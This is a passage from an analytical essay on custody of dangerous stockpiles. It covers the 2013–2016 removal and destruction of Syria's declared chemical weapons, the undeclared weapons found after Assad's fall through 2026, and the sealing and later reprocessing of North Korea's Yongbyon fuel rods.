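### Why no country would host the destruction

The United States could offer equipment to a country willing to host the destruction of the weapons. Its army had built a transportable unit for neutralising chemical agents and demonstrated it in June 2013, two months before the Ghouta attack. The host country would mainly have had to provide a port, a site and permission.

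The United States approached Norway first, in late September. CBS News reported that Norway was asked to help destroy about 50 tonnes of mustard agent and 300 to 500 tonnes of nerve agent ingredients. Norway declined on 25 October. WGBH's *Norway Says It Can't Destroy Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2013) lists the foreign ministry's reasons as the short deadline, regulations, the lack of a suitable port and a lack of capacity to treat some of the waste. The foreign minister, Børge Brende, also mentioned legal questions about accepting such weapons, according to NewsInEnglish.no.

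Albania was the next serious candidate to host the destruction. It was close to Syria and had destroyed its own stock of about 15 tonnes of mustard agent in 2006 and 2007. It is also a NATO member that seldom refuses American requests, and its government had agreed "in principle" to contribute, as DW's *Albania declines to host destruction of Syria's chemical weapons* (2013) reported. Days of street protests followed. Officials in Greece, Italy and Macedonia said they would want to be consulted, and some Kosovo Albanians threatened to boycott Albania's beaches, according to the Tirana Times. On 15 November Prime Minister Edi Rama announced on live television that Albania could not take part because it had "no capacity" to do so. More than 4,000 protesters cheered, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Albania refuses to host Syria chemical arsenal destruction* (2013).

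Rama's reason is not very convincing, because Albania had also lacked the capacity in 2006, when a German contractor brought in a plant and ran it with American and European money. That experience probably made the government less willing to host a second project. Walker (2014), in *Syrian Chemical Weapons Destruction*, cites reports that the government was frustrated because toxic waste from the first project had still not been cleared. Norway's reasons are stronger because the deadline was very short, though it could have sent the waste abroad, as the United States later did.

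Mauroni lists Italy, Jordan, France, Belgium, Germany and Russia among the other countries that Washington asked. All refused, which he attributes more to public perception than to any real danger. France, Belgium and Russia had long experience of destroying chemical munitions. On the day Albania refused, the OPCW's council adopted its timetable for destruction abroad without knowing where the destruction would take place.

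The same countries were much more willing to do smaller parts of the job. Norway provided a cargo ship and a naval escort, Italy provided a port for half a day, and Germany burned some of the waste. When the OPCW invited companies to treat the rest of the waste and the less dangerous chemicals, 35 expressed interest and 14 submitted bids. The quantities were small by industrial standards. The Finnish plant that took most of the waste, about 6,000 tonnes, handles about 1.5 million tonnes a year. Voters seem to have objected mainly to the words "chemical weapons" and to the prospect of their country becoming the place where such material is sent.

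A host would also have faced the political backlash alone, while every country in the region shared the benefit. Iran's uranium, by contrast, has willing custodians and is worth money to anyone with reactors to fuel. Syria's chemicals met Williamson's condition that the holder should have little reason to keep the hostage, but for the same reason nobody wanted to hold them.

In the end the United States took the most dangerous chemicals and destroyed them on a ship in international waters, where it needed no host country's permission. People around the Mediterranean objected to that too, but no government was in a position to refuse on their behalf. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Chemical Weapons Removed from Syria* (2014) describes a protest by 5,000 people in Crete and a boycott of the European elections on the island of Gavdos.

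The final custodian of Syria's most dangerous chemicals was therefore a state that had threatened to attack it. Iran would find a similar arrangement hard to accept for its uranium. Syria could accept it more easily because it had already agreed that the chemicals would be destroyed and had the right to send observers.

### From the storage sites to the incinerators

Syria gave the OPCW a first list on 19 September 2013 and a formal declaration on 23 October. The declaration covered more than 20 sites, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 1,230 empty munitions. Almost all the chemicals were ingredients that Syrian forces would have mixed shortly before use. The only finished agent was about 20 tonnes of mustard. American and Russian officials had compared intelligence on the stockpile before agreeing the framework, so inspectors could check Syria's declaration against other information. The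 declaration later turned out to have serious omissions, however.

Inspectors arrived at the start of October. While Syria still held the chemicals, its personnel destroyed the equipment for producing agents, mixing them and filling weapons, and the OPCW verified the work. The two councils had set 1 November as the deadline. By then the OPCW had also sealed all the declared chemicals, according to an AFP report carried by Rappler. By mid-November Syria had destroyed more than 60 percent of its empty bombs and warheads.

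This sequence was sensible. Syrian soldiers still guarded the stores and could have broken the seals, but without the declared equipment and munitions, the army could not easily have turned the sealed ingredients into usable weapons. The rival therefore gained some security in the first five weeks, well before anything left the country.

Syria then had to bring the chemicals by road from sites around the country to Latakia, its main port. It still had full physical control of them on this leg. The OPCW and the UN, which had formed a Joint Mission to oversee the removal, trained Syrian personnel to handle the material safely, but no foreign force guarded the convoys. Syria asked for armoured vehicles and electronic equipment to protect the convoys against bombs. Western governments refused because the army could have used them against the rebels, according to another AFP report on Rappler.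 Russia sent more than 130 trucks, as well as armoured personnel carriers.

Two cargo ships, the Danish *Ark Futura* and the Norwegian *Taiko*, waited off Cyprus and came into Latakia for a few hours whenever a load was ready. The first load left on 7 January 2014. Under the OPCW's rule, Syria lost possession and control of the chemicals when they left its territory. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Russian warships guarded the cargo. The presence of Russia and China probably made it easier for Syria to hand over its weapons to two NATO members.

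The American ship, the *Cape Ray*, could not enter Syrian waters. It waited in Spain until the *Ark Futura* had finished collecting the chemicals. The two ships met on 1 July at Gioia Tauro, a port in southern Italy, where crews moved about 600 tonnes of cargo to the *Cape Ray*. Between 7 July and mid-August, its crew used two of the army's neutralisation units in the hold to neutralise 581 tonnes of sarin precursor and 19.8 tonnes of mustard. The OPCW's *U.S. Completes Destruction of Sarin Precursors from Syria on the Cape Ray* (2014) records that OPCW inspectors aboard monitored the work continuously. The job took 42 days. The Pentagon had announced 60, and an official later told the Arms Control Association that this was partly to avoid pressure over an artificial deadline.

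The *Cape Ray* delivered its waste to Germany and Finland. The two cargo ships took the less dangerous chemicals directly to plants in Finland, Britain and Texas, and the OPCW tracked the material until the companies had destroyed it. Mauroni gives figures for where the material went.

| Place of destruction | Material | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | Isopropyl alcohol | about 130 |
| *Cape Ray* | Sarin precursor and mustard agent | 601 |
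| Finland | Other chemicals | 320 |
| Britain | Other chemicals | 187 |
| United States | Other chemicals | 60 |
| Total | | about 1,298 |

Walker assigns a larger share to Texas, and the OPCW's final count of the declared stockpile was 1,308 tonnes, but the total is close enough that no significant quantity of declared material can have gone missing in transit. The handover worked, and the weak point was Syria's initial declaration.

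### The missed deadlines

The OPCW's council had split the removal into stages. Mustard agent and the main nerve agent ingredients were to leave first, and everything else five weeks later.

| Step | Deadline | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous chemicals out of Syria | 31 December 2013 | 23 June 2014 |
| Other chemicals out of Syria | 5 February 2014 | 23 June 2014 |
| Mustard agent and sarin precursor destroyed | 31 March 2014 | Mid-August 2014 |
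| Last of the other chemicals destroyed | 30 June 2014 | January 2016 |

None of the chemicals had reached Latakia by the end of December. Syria had moved about half of them by late March, but it missed a renegotiated deadline of 27 April with about 8 percent left to move. That last load, roughly 100 tonnes, stayed at a site near Damascus for another two months. It left Latakia on 23 June aboard the Danish ship *Ark Futura*, in the nineteenth shipment. The *Ark Futura* also had to carry some of the *Taiko*'s cargo, because the *Taiko* had already sailed on its own schedule.

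Syria and Russia blamed the fighting for the delay in removing the chemicals, while American officials said that Syria was dragging its feet. Arms Control Association's *Last Chemical Arms Materials Leave Syria* reports both explanations, but the timing of the last shipment favours the American one. Syria moved the chemicals in June, within days of a meeting at which many OPCW members had criticised the delay. A State Department spokesman said that the road from the last site had become more dangerous in the preceding weeks, and a Russian diplomat agreed that militants had "infested" the area. Because Syria moved the chemicals despite the increased risk, danger alone does not explain why it had not done so in the spring.

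Syria may have held back the last load to gain leverage in a dispute with the OPCW's council over 12 former production sites, seven of them hangars and five underground. Syria wanted to convert the sites to other uses, which the convention allows if other members approve, while the United States and others wanted them destroyed. But the two sides did not settle the dispute until 24 July, a month after the last chemicals had left, so if Syria was using them as leverage, it gave them up before it had an agreement.

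Under the settlement, Syria would demolish the hangars and permanently plug the parts of the tunnels connected with chemical weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *Syrian Chemicals Destroyed on U.S. Ship*, the OPCW would install sensors to monitor the plugs and could inspect the closed sections for five years. The rest of the tunnels remained usable, and the people who had worked in them kept their knowledge.

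The delay did less harm than the table suggests. The *Cape Ray* did not leave Virginia until 27 January, so the United States could not have begun destroying anything in December even if Syria had delivered on time. Syria's army also had limited use for the chemicals it still held, because its declared mixing and filling equipment was gone. A more immediate worry was that a rebel group would capture the chemicals, and six extra months of storage in a war zone made that more likely.

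### Why Syria agreed

Assad had long treated chemical weapons as a deterrent against Israel, but he gave them up within weeks of a threat of air strikes. Western governments attribute his decision to that threat, while Syria and Russia describe a voluntary process between the OPCW and a consenting government. For *The Syrian chemical weapons disarmament process in context*, Makdisi and Pison Hindawi (2017) interviewed many of the people involved and heard both accounts, which they call "apparently contradictory".

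Notte (2020), who interviewed American and Russian officials, ranks credible coercion first among the causes. One Russian diplomat told her that the Assad government "had a gun to its head", a remark that deserves some weight because it contradicts Russia's official position. The timing also supports her account. According to Mauroni, before the Ghouta attack Senator Richard Lugar had suggested a joint American and Russian effort to eliminate the stockpile, but Russian officials turned him down, saying that Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined within days once American strikes seemed likely.

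It is less clear how credible the threat was by 9 September. Britain had dropped out, and Obama had handed the decision to Congress. Zanders and Trapp also doubt that selective strikes would have changed the course of the war or disabled the chemical programme. But Assad was fighting for survival, and he could not know how Congress would vote or whether a limited attack would stay limited. He also had less to lose than before by giving up the weapons, and a fairly weak threat can be enough to make a government give up weapons it has little use for. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued at the time that they had become "an enormous liability that cannot be used".

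The terms give stronger support to the argument for consent. Syria kept control of its own convoys, remained the legal owner to the end, paid nothing for destruction abroad and, with Russia's help, avoided a resolution that authorised force. On 16 October the UN and the OPCW sent Syria a draft agreement on the inspectors' status, but the talks ran past the 1 November deadline. The Trench describes this as normal behaviour for a state that does not regard itself as defeated. Notte also finds it notable that Syria successfully insisted on consent, because outside powers had treated Iraq much more coercively.

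Assad also benefited because the United States and its allies needed his government to stay in place and cooperate for most of a year. Only his army could bring the chemicals to the port. No document mentions this benefit, but the rebels saw it at once. Zanders and Trapp report that most of them rejected the framework because of the international legitimacy it gave him.

The bargain also gave Syria rather less assurance than it gave the United States. Syria gave up material it could not get back, in return only for a US promise not to attack, which Washington could reconsider at any time. Small shipments gave Syria some protection, because the United States had a reason not to wreck the deal while part of the stockpile remained in the country. That would be a motive for going slowly, though no Syrian official seems to have admitted to it.

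The United States and Russia, though hostile to each other, agreed on this complicated plan in three days, which neither coercion nor bargaining explains. Bleek and Kramer (2016), in an article also called *Eliminating Syria's Chemical Weapons*, credit the year of preparation before the Ghouta attack, most of it in the Pentagon. American officials had begun to worry in 2012 that rebels might capture the stockpile. In January 2013 they set up a group to plan its disposal, and the US Army built its neutralisation unit as part of that work. American and Russian security officials had also been meeting since autumn 2012 to compare what they knew about Syria's sites. They drew up a planning document, the "universal matrix", which Kerry and Lavrov adopted in Geneva as the basis for the operation.

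This preparation mattered because Assad's offer to give up the weapons came suddenly and under pressure, and might not have lasted. If the Americans had started designing equipment only in September 2013, Syria would have had many more months to reconsider, with the threat of strikes fading and the chemicals still in its stores. The preparation cannot have persuaded Assad to make the offer, and there is no sign that he knew about most of it.

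## The chemical weapons Syria did not declare

By January 2016 contractors and governments had destroyed all the chemicals that Syria shipped out under the 2013 deal. The OPCW could check those shipments against Syria's declaration, but that could not reveal anything Syria had left out. Inspectors soon had reason to think the declaration was incomplete, and investigators blamed Syrian forces for new attacks with sarin and chlorine. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government helped inspectors find some of the missing weapons.

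### Twenty-six unexplained discrepancies

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to examine Syria's declaration and ask about inconsistencies. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May 2026, reports that 26 issues have been opened since then, of which 7 have been resolved. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria did not declare or could not account for.

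The number of issues is a poor measure of how much Syria hid. One issue might concern a few missing records and another a whole production site. Some may not involve hidden weapons at all, because a government that used up a batch of chemicals in tests and kept no proof leaves the same gap in its accounts as one that hid the batch. Iran would have the same difficulty proving its account if it said that some of its uranium had leaked away after the 2025 strikes. But inspectors had a measured figure for Iran's stock before the strikes, whereas they never had a reliable starting total for Syria.

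### How inspectors detect an omission

Inspectors can compare what a state obtained with what it declares. If A is the amount of a chemical that the state bought or made, D the amount it declares and C the amount it says it used up or lost, the gap is

G = A − D − C

Suppose purchase records suggest that a state made 1,000 tonnes of an ingredient. It declares 900 tonnes and says it used 80 in tests, leaving 20 unaccounted for. If the records are accurate only to within 3 percent, the state may have made anything from 970 to 1,030 tonnes, so the gap could be anywhere from zero to 50 tonnes. The figure of 80 tonnes also comes only from the state. Small errors matter in a programme as large as Syria's, because 1 percent of 1,300 tonnes is 13 tonnes, more than half the weight of all the mustard agent Syria declared.

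A material balance like this can show that something is missing but not where it went. Samples help show where it went, because chemical agents leave traces and break down into recognisable products. In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. Such traces can disprove a government's account of a site, but they don't show how much agent was once there.

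Inspectors use documents and interviews to decide where to take samples. By February 2026 they had collected more than 6,000 documents from the places they visited, and the Syrian authorities had handed over another 34 sealed boxes. In August 2025, former weapons experts told inspectors about storage containers and gas cylinders near Aleppo that Syria had never declared. Weapons scientists have little reason to reveal such a secret while the government that ordered them to keep it is still in power, which helps explain why inspectors learned so much more after Assad had gone.

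None of these methods can prove that a declaration is complete. Each site that inspectors clear makes a hidden stock less likely, but a country has too many warehouses to search them all, so inspectors must eventually decide that they have searched enough.

### The attacks after 2014

A state can explain away a gap in its records more easily than the use of a weapon it claims to have given up. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces used chemical weapons several times after the last declared chemicals left the country. In June 2018, the OPCW's members authorized its staff to identify attackers, and in 2020 its investigators attributed three attacks on the town of Ltamenah to the Syrian air force. They concluded that aircraft dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March 2017, and that a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town's hospital on 25 March.

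An earlier joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW had blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It found that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. If that is right, Syria had not handed over all of that ingredient, because none of the removed material went back to Syria.

The investigations have continued since Assad's fall. In January 2026 the OPCW issued a fifth attribution report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The OPCW's monthly report for February summarises it. Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a military helicopter from Hama airbase dropped at least one yellow cylinder near a hospital built into a cave system. The cylinder burst, injuring 35 people the investigators could name and affecting dozens more.

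"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and Russia has never accepted the findings. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting in September 2026, records Russia saying that armed groups had repeatedly controlled large parts of Syria, and that the extremist group Islamic State had used chemical agents, including at Marea in 2015. Russia is right that Islamic State used chemical agents, but the group had no air force, so its attacks do not explain the bombs and cylinders that fell from aircraft.

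In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in March 2017, declare every chemical weapon it still had, and resolve the open issues with its first declaration. Syria did none of these. In April 2021 the OPCW's full membership suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. It was also mild, since a government that had gassed its own citizens was unlikely to reform to regain its vote. The Security Council never imposed the measures it had threatened in 2013 if Syria did not comply.

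### Why nobody could take the chlorine away

Syria would still have had chlorine even if its declaration had been complete and everything declared had been removed, because it needed chlorine to treat drinking water and make many ordinary products. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for such uses by banning toxic chemicals according to their purpose. A cylinder of chlorine kept at a waterworks to treat water is legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if an army intends to drop it on people. Under the 2020 decision, Syria therefore had to declare only the chlorine it intended for prohibited purposes, so declaring any would have meant admitting a violation.

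A custodian would have achieved rather little by taking every chlorine cylinder in Syria, because manufacturers make chlorine from salt and Syria could also have imported it. The weapon at Kafr Zeita was a pressurised container that broke when it hit the ground, so there was also no specialised munition to hand over.

Custody reassures a rival when the owner can do without the material and would need a long time to replace it. Sarin ingredients meet both conditions fairly well, and so does enriched uranium if the owner's centrifuges are limited. Chlorine meets neither condition, so governments that wanted to stop its use had to rely on catching and punishing the attackers afterwards, which they did badly for most of the war.

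### What inspectors found after Assad

The OPCW has repeatedly said that Syria is still bound by its obligations after the change of government in December 2024. The new government wanted to help inspectors, who began visiting sites in March 2025. They have been in the country continuously since October 2025, except for some weeks in spring 2026.

Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. In September 2025, the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* reported that the OPCW had information that more than 100 others may have been involved, and that samples from one of them contained evidence of nerve agents. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations and thought that Syria might have to declare at least four of them, though they still had to establish what had happened there. Some of the suspected locations will probably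 turn out to be harmless, and others may no longer contain any evidence.

In October 2025 the OPCW's council decided that Syria could, in exceptional cases, destroy chemical weapons where they were found and under a faster procedure. In 2013 the war had made destruction inside Syria impractical, so the weapons were removed by sea. By 2025 Syria wanted to get rid of the weapons, and inspectors expected to find smaller quantities, some of them probably too corroded to move safely. Russia objected that the decision set a dangerous precedent. That seems overstated, since the convention's normal rule is that countries destroy their chemical weapons at home.

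Destroying old bombs quickly also risks losing evidence of past attacks, and Syria says it is preparing its first trial over the use of chemical weapons. The council therefore required any fast procedure to preserve that evidence, protect people and the environment, and allow for proper verification.

### The missing cylinders near Aleppo

A friendly government can still lose track of material. Inspectors had known since August 2025 about the site near Aleppo that the former experts described, but they could not visit it safely until 27 January 2026. They expected to find large containers for chemical ingredients and 75 cylinders that might count as chemical weapons. More than a dozen of the containers had been emptied, and the cylinders were gone.

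The Syrian officials with the inspectors said they did not know where the cylinders were. A day later the authorities said that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors went to the scrapyard and saw pieces that may have come from gas cylinders. The army opened an investigation, which was still going on in May.

On 10 December, only two weeks before the cylinders left, the OPCW had written to Syria about the need to keep suspected sites intact. The loss may well have been an accident, in which somebody took the cylinders for scrap metal without realising they were evidence. Syria openly admitted the loss, which counts in its favour, though inspectors were already on the site when it did. But for five months the OPCW knew roughly what was there and had no control over it. A guard or a few seals might have saved the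 cylinders. Now that the cylinders are gone, inspectors may never be able to say what they held or whether all 75 reached the scrapyard.

### The finds of May 2026

The OPCW's staff left Syria on 17 March 2026 because of security threats. Syria's ambassador to the UN later complained that repeated Israeli attacks had at times stopped the work altogether. Inspectors returned in the spring, and in early May a team set out for several undeclared sites that the OPCW considered a high priority. The United Nations (2026) places these sites in the triangle between Hama, Homs and Latakia.

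The team found dozens of undeclared munitions there, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some were aerial bombs of the type dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Others were rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack, which led to the removal of Syria's declared stockpile. Syria must have either left these weapons out of its declaration or made them later, and it was obliged to declare them in either case.

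At the Security Council in June, Britain's delegate called the find further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world. Russia's delegate told the OPCW's supporters to "cool their ardour" and said the organisation was assigning blame before a proper investigation. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* records both statements. The find makes the investigators' account more likely, because they had said the air force used such bombs at a time when, according to Syria's declaration, it had no chemical weapons. But a matching type of bomb doesn't prove who dropped one in 2017, and Russia is right to ask for more evidence.

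UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* overstates the discovery's importance by saying that it "closes a long-standing gap" in Syria's accounts. In the same article, France's delegate warns that the find has only begun to reveal the hidden programme, and all 19 issues were still open three months later.

### Restoring Syria's rights

In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration. It added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, some empty munitions and the two sites, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs, where it was storing the new finds. On 9 July the OPCW's council restored the rights Syria had lost in 2021. Russia and the United States joined the consensus.

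Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back only after completing all three steps set in 2020. In November 2025 the members made it possible to restore them sooner by allowing the council to decide in light of "any progress made". In May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had still not completed any of the steps.

The council's decision is understandable, because the suspension punished a government that no longer existed, and the new one was opening sites and handing over papers. Under a strict reading, the new government would have had to wait until inspectors had answered questions that perhaps nobody living can answer. But the council gave up one of its few means of pressure while the most important questions were open, and it would need that pressure if a later Syrian government lost interest in the search.

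### Forty-two bombs and a missile

In August inspectors confirmed that the stores matched the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The OPCW had not verified the destruction of any chemical munitions from Syria since 2014. The council had approved storage agreements and a detailed plan in July, so the bombs seem to have gone through the ordinary procedure rather than the fast one.

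The bombs were empty and fell under the convention's category three, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) explains as unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemical weapons. Destroying the bombs stops anyone from filling them, but it does not account for the agent that would have gone inside.

On 23 November Raed al-Saleh, Syria's minister for emergencies, told the OPCW's annual conference that Syria had destroyed a first chemical missile under the organisation's verification. He called this a historic turning point, according to Shatta (2026), *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, an article for Syria's state news agency. It is unclear how the missile relates to the 42 bombs. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's head, spoke about the bombs the next day and did not mention a missile, judging by the same agency's report in Ibrahim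 (2026), *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. The minister may have meant one of the Ghouta-type rockets, which American officials said in September were also due for destruction.

Dallafior added that in early November a team had identified what it believes is equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Inspectors were still making such finds two years after Assad's fall, and with the government's help.

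### Did the 2013 removal fail?

Critics of the removal say that it certified a false declaration and relieved the pressure on Assad, who kept gassing people. Defenders say that it removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that Assad could have used or armed groups could have captured, and that it gave inspectors a mandate that later proved useful. Both sides have good evidence, partly because they are judging different things.

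The OPCW certified that the chemicals Syria declared had been destroyed, but it never accepted the declaration as accurate and complete, so the charge that it certified a false declaration is only half right. Politicians were less careful. Secretary of State John Kerry said on American television in July 2014 that all of Syria's chemical weapons were out of the country. A rival that believed him would have felt safer than it was and had less reason to keep pressing Syria about the gaps in its declaration.

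This was a failure of verification. The custodians lost no significant quantity of what they received and returned none of it. A better ship, a stricter custodian or different ownership rules would not have helped, because the sarin used in 2017 had never been in anyone's custody. The removal could deal with at most the stock Syria had declared, and it did not reduce the undeclared stock.

The critics' complaint that the deal eased pressure on Assad is about enforcement. The threat of air strikes did recede once he was cooperating. But the strikes planned in 2013 would have left most of the stockpile where it was, so the critics have to explain what continued pressure would have achieved. The deal also did not rule out force for good. The United States struck Syria in April 2017, after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and again with Britain and France a year later, but these strikes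 did not end the programme.

The defenders' best evidence is the events of December 2024. Assad's government collapsed within days, and the OPCW's inspectors did not begin visiting sites until the following March. Even a year later, under a cooperative government, 75 cylinders could disappear into a scrapyard. Several hundred tonnes of sarin ingredients in army depots that winter would have been far more dangerous. Russia's reminder about Islamic State supports the defenders, because it shows that at least one armed group was willing to use chemical agents when it could get them.

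Their claim is harder to support if they mean that the removal took away nearly everything. Inspectors have found far less than 1,300 tonnes so far, but they have visited only a small part of their list of sites, and the OPCW still says the undeclared quantities may be large. The total is unknown, so the share that Syria gave up is too. The removal still left Syria with 1,300 tonnes less than it would otherwise have had, and it was worth doing whatever the total was.

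Under Assad, the mandate produced 26 well-documented questions, several findings of guilt and the suspension of Syria's voting rights, but it could not make him open a warehouse. It became much more useful when a new government wanted the search to succeed. If Assad had never joined the convention, that government could have joined by itself, as many states have, but inspectors would have started in 2025 without a declaration to test, ten years of recorded contradictions, or samples of the original stockpile to compare with whatever they found.

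The 2013 agreement might have led Syria to declare more of its chemical weapons if the outside powers had withheld part of Assad's reward until the declaration was complete. Instead, they agreed not to bomb him if he handed over what he had declared. After the last shipment left in June 2014, he had little more to gain by answering the assessment team's questions, and an honest answer would have exposed him to new accusations. A later reward for correcting the declaration, or a promise not to punish late admissions, would at least have given him a motive to answer. He probably would not have accepted such an offer while he was still using the weapons.

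## Stockpiles sealed in place: North Korea, Nepal and a proposal for warheads

Seals can keep a scrap dealer away from a stockpile like the one near Aleppo, but they protect much less well against an owner that wants its material back. From 1994 to 2002 North Korea kept about 8,000 used fuel rods under international monitoring. It then cut the seals and, by its own account, extracted enough plutonium for several bombs in about six months. Nepal's army and its Maoist rebels locked up equal numbers of weapons in 2007 and did not go back to war. In the 1990s Stansfield Turner, a former head of the CIA, proposed storing American and Russian warheads away from their missiles while observers from the other side kept count. In all three schemes the owner could take its stockpile back at any time.

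### The fuel rods at Yongbyon

The rods came from a small reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, that makes about 6 kg of plutonium a year. The plutonium forms inside the fuel and cannot be used in a weapon until a plant dissolves the rods and separates it out, a process called reprocessing. North Korea also had a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. The rods held an estimated 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, enough for five or six weapons according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

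In October 1994, North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States after an 18-month crisis over its threat to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea would freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring and later dismantle them. In return, it would get power reactors less suited to making weapons material and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The *Agreed Framework* (in PA-X, a database of peace agreements) says the spent fuel rods would be stored safely while the new reactors were built, then disposed of without being reprocessed in North Korea. A May 1996 fact sheet hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (1996) describes the final step as shipping the rods out of the country.

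The two governments left the firmest assurance, North Korea giving up the rods, until last. North Korea would keep them while it waited for the reactors, which protected it if the United States defaulted. In the meantime, the United States would have only a promise backed by monitoring.

Putting the rods into temporary storage took longer than planned. Between 1995 and June 2000, American and North Korean teams packed them into 400 steel canisters, 20 to a canister, and lowered them into a deep pool of water, which blocks the radiation. The teams fixed locking plates over the canisters, and the IAEA added seals and cameras. Siegfried Hecker, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the work in testimony to the US Senate after visiting Yongbyon (Hecker, 2004, *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*).

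The arrangement protected very well against secret theft by the owner. Each canister held roughly 60 to 75 grams of plutonium, so North Korea would have had to empty around 70 to 80 of them to get enough for one bomb. It could hardly have done that unnoticed with cameras running and inspectors living on the site.

### How North Korea took the rods back

North Korea acted openly when it moved to take the rods. In October 2002 the United States said that a North Korean official had admitted to a hidden uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied having. The fuel oil shipments stopped, and North Korean officials told Hecker that American actions that November had ended their interest in the Agreed Framework. On 12 December North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras and warned that it would otherwise act alone.

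The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) records that North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December, cut every seal at the pool and disabled its cameras the next day, and had done the same at the reprocessing plant by 24 December. The inspectors watched this happen. Yousry Abushady, who ran the agency's North Korean inspections, told the IAEA that staff covered the cameras and pointed them at the wall, though the inspectors saved the recordings from all 15. On 27 December North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to fly out on New Year's Eve.

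North Korea argued that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States, so the IAEA had no say in ending it. That was true of the freeze, but North Korea had also accepted IAEA safeguards as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and these required monitoring of the rods with or without a freeze. The agency offered to switch to monitoring under those safeguards and sent a list of the seals that would have to stay. North Korea ignored it. The legal question made little practical difference, because the rods were in North Korea's possession and the agency had only two people on the site.

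By North Korea's account, the plant began reprocessing the rods in mid-January 2003 and finished at the end of June. Its engineers told Hecker that it could handle 375 kg of fuel a day. At that rate, the 50 tonnes of fuel would take 133 days, well within the period North Korea gave. North Korea would have had enough plutonium for one bomb, about 5 kg, after three or four weeks of reprocessing, only seven or eight weeks after it cut the seals. Turning the plutonium into metal would have added some time.

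The account was hard to verify. The Congressional Research Service notes that North Korean officials had already claimed in April 2003 that they had reprocessed all the rods. Few people believed them, and the date they later gave Hecker contradicts that claim. In January 2004 Hecker found canisters missing or open. He picked a closed one at random, and it was empty too. He could not confirm that the plant had run in 2003, and he acknowledged that North Korea might have moved the rods elsewhere, at serious risk to its own workers. In later slides, published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, he states without qualification that North Korea reprocessed the rods. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

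### What the seals achieved

North Korea left the rods in the pool for eight years because it wanted the oil and the reactors, not because the rods were sealed. The seals let the United States check that the rods were still there, and without that check Washington would probably have stopped sending oil.

Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, judged that North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003 without the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The rods account for only five or six of those. Most of the rest would have had to come from two much larger reactors on which North Korea stopped work in 1994. North Korean officials told Hecker that the first of these had been within a year of completion. When he drove past it ten years later, the concrete had cracked and the steel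 had corroded, and he thought finishing it would take far more than a year. The freeze did its most lasting damage to the weapons programme by leaving this half-built reactor to decay. The sealed reprocessing plant, by contrast, was in good repair.

The seals worked almost perfectly as a warning system. North Korea gave ten days' notice, and the United States knew at once when it opened the pool. But the warning covered only the decision to take the rods back. After the inspectors left, the outside world had to rely on satellites, which detected trucks moving fuel rods at Yongbyon. Wolfsthal (2003), in *Getting Back to Go*, pointed out that the trucks might have been taking used rods to the reprocessing plant or new ones to the reactor. He also thought North Korea might be crossing an American "red line", but nobody stopped it. If North Korea's dates are right, the reprocessing was over by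 the time six governments met in Beijing in August to discuss the crisis.

More warning might not have helped, because a warning helps a rival only if it has a response it is willing to use. The United States could have bombed the plant, but that would have risked a war on the Korean peninsula, and it had already cut off the oil, its easiest form of pressure.

Removing the rods would have helped even if the United States had done nothing. If they had left the country in 2000, as soon as the canisters were full, North Korea would have had to make new plutonium in a reactor that produces 6 kg a year. It restarted the reactor in February 2003, so it would have needed until about the end of that year to make enough for one bomb, and four or five years to replace everything the rods contained. It would then still have had to reprocess the new fuel. A rival can learn from a seal that the owner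 has reached for its stockpile, but removal forces the owner to make a new one, as Iran had to after it shipped its enriched uranium to Russia in 2015.

North Korea had an obvious reason not to agree to early removal, since it would have given up its plutonium years before the reactors were ready. The United States did eventually stop delivering oil, though Americans would answer that North Korea had cheated first with its enrichment programme. Either way, the rods were North Korea's only security against an American default, and it used them as Iran later used its stored centrifuges.

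### Nepal's containers
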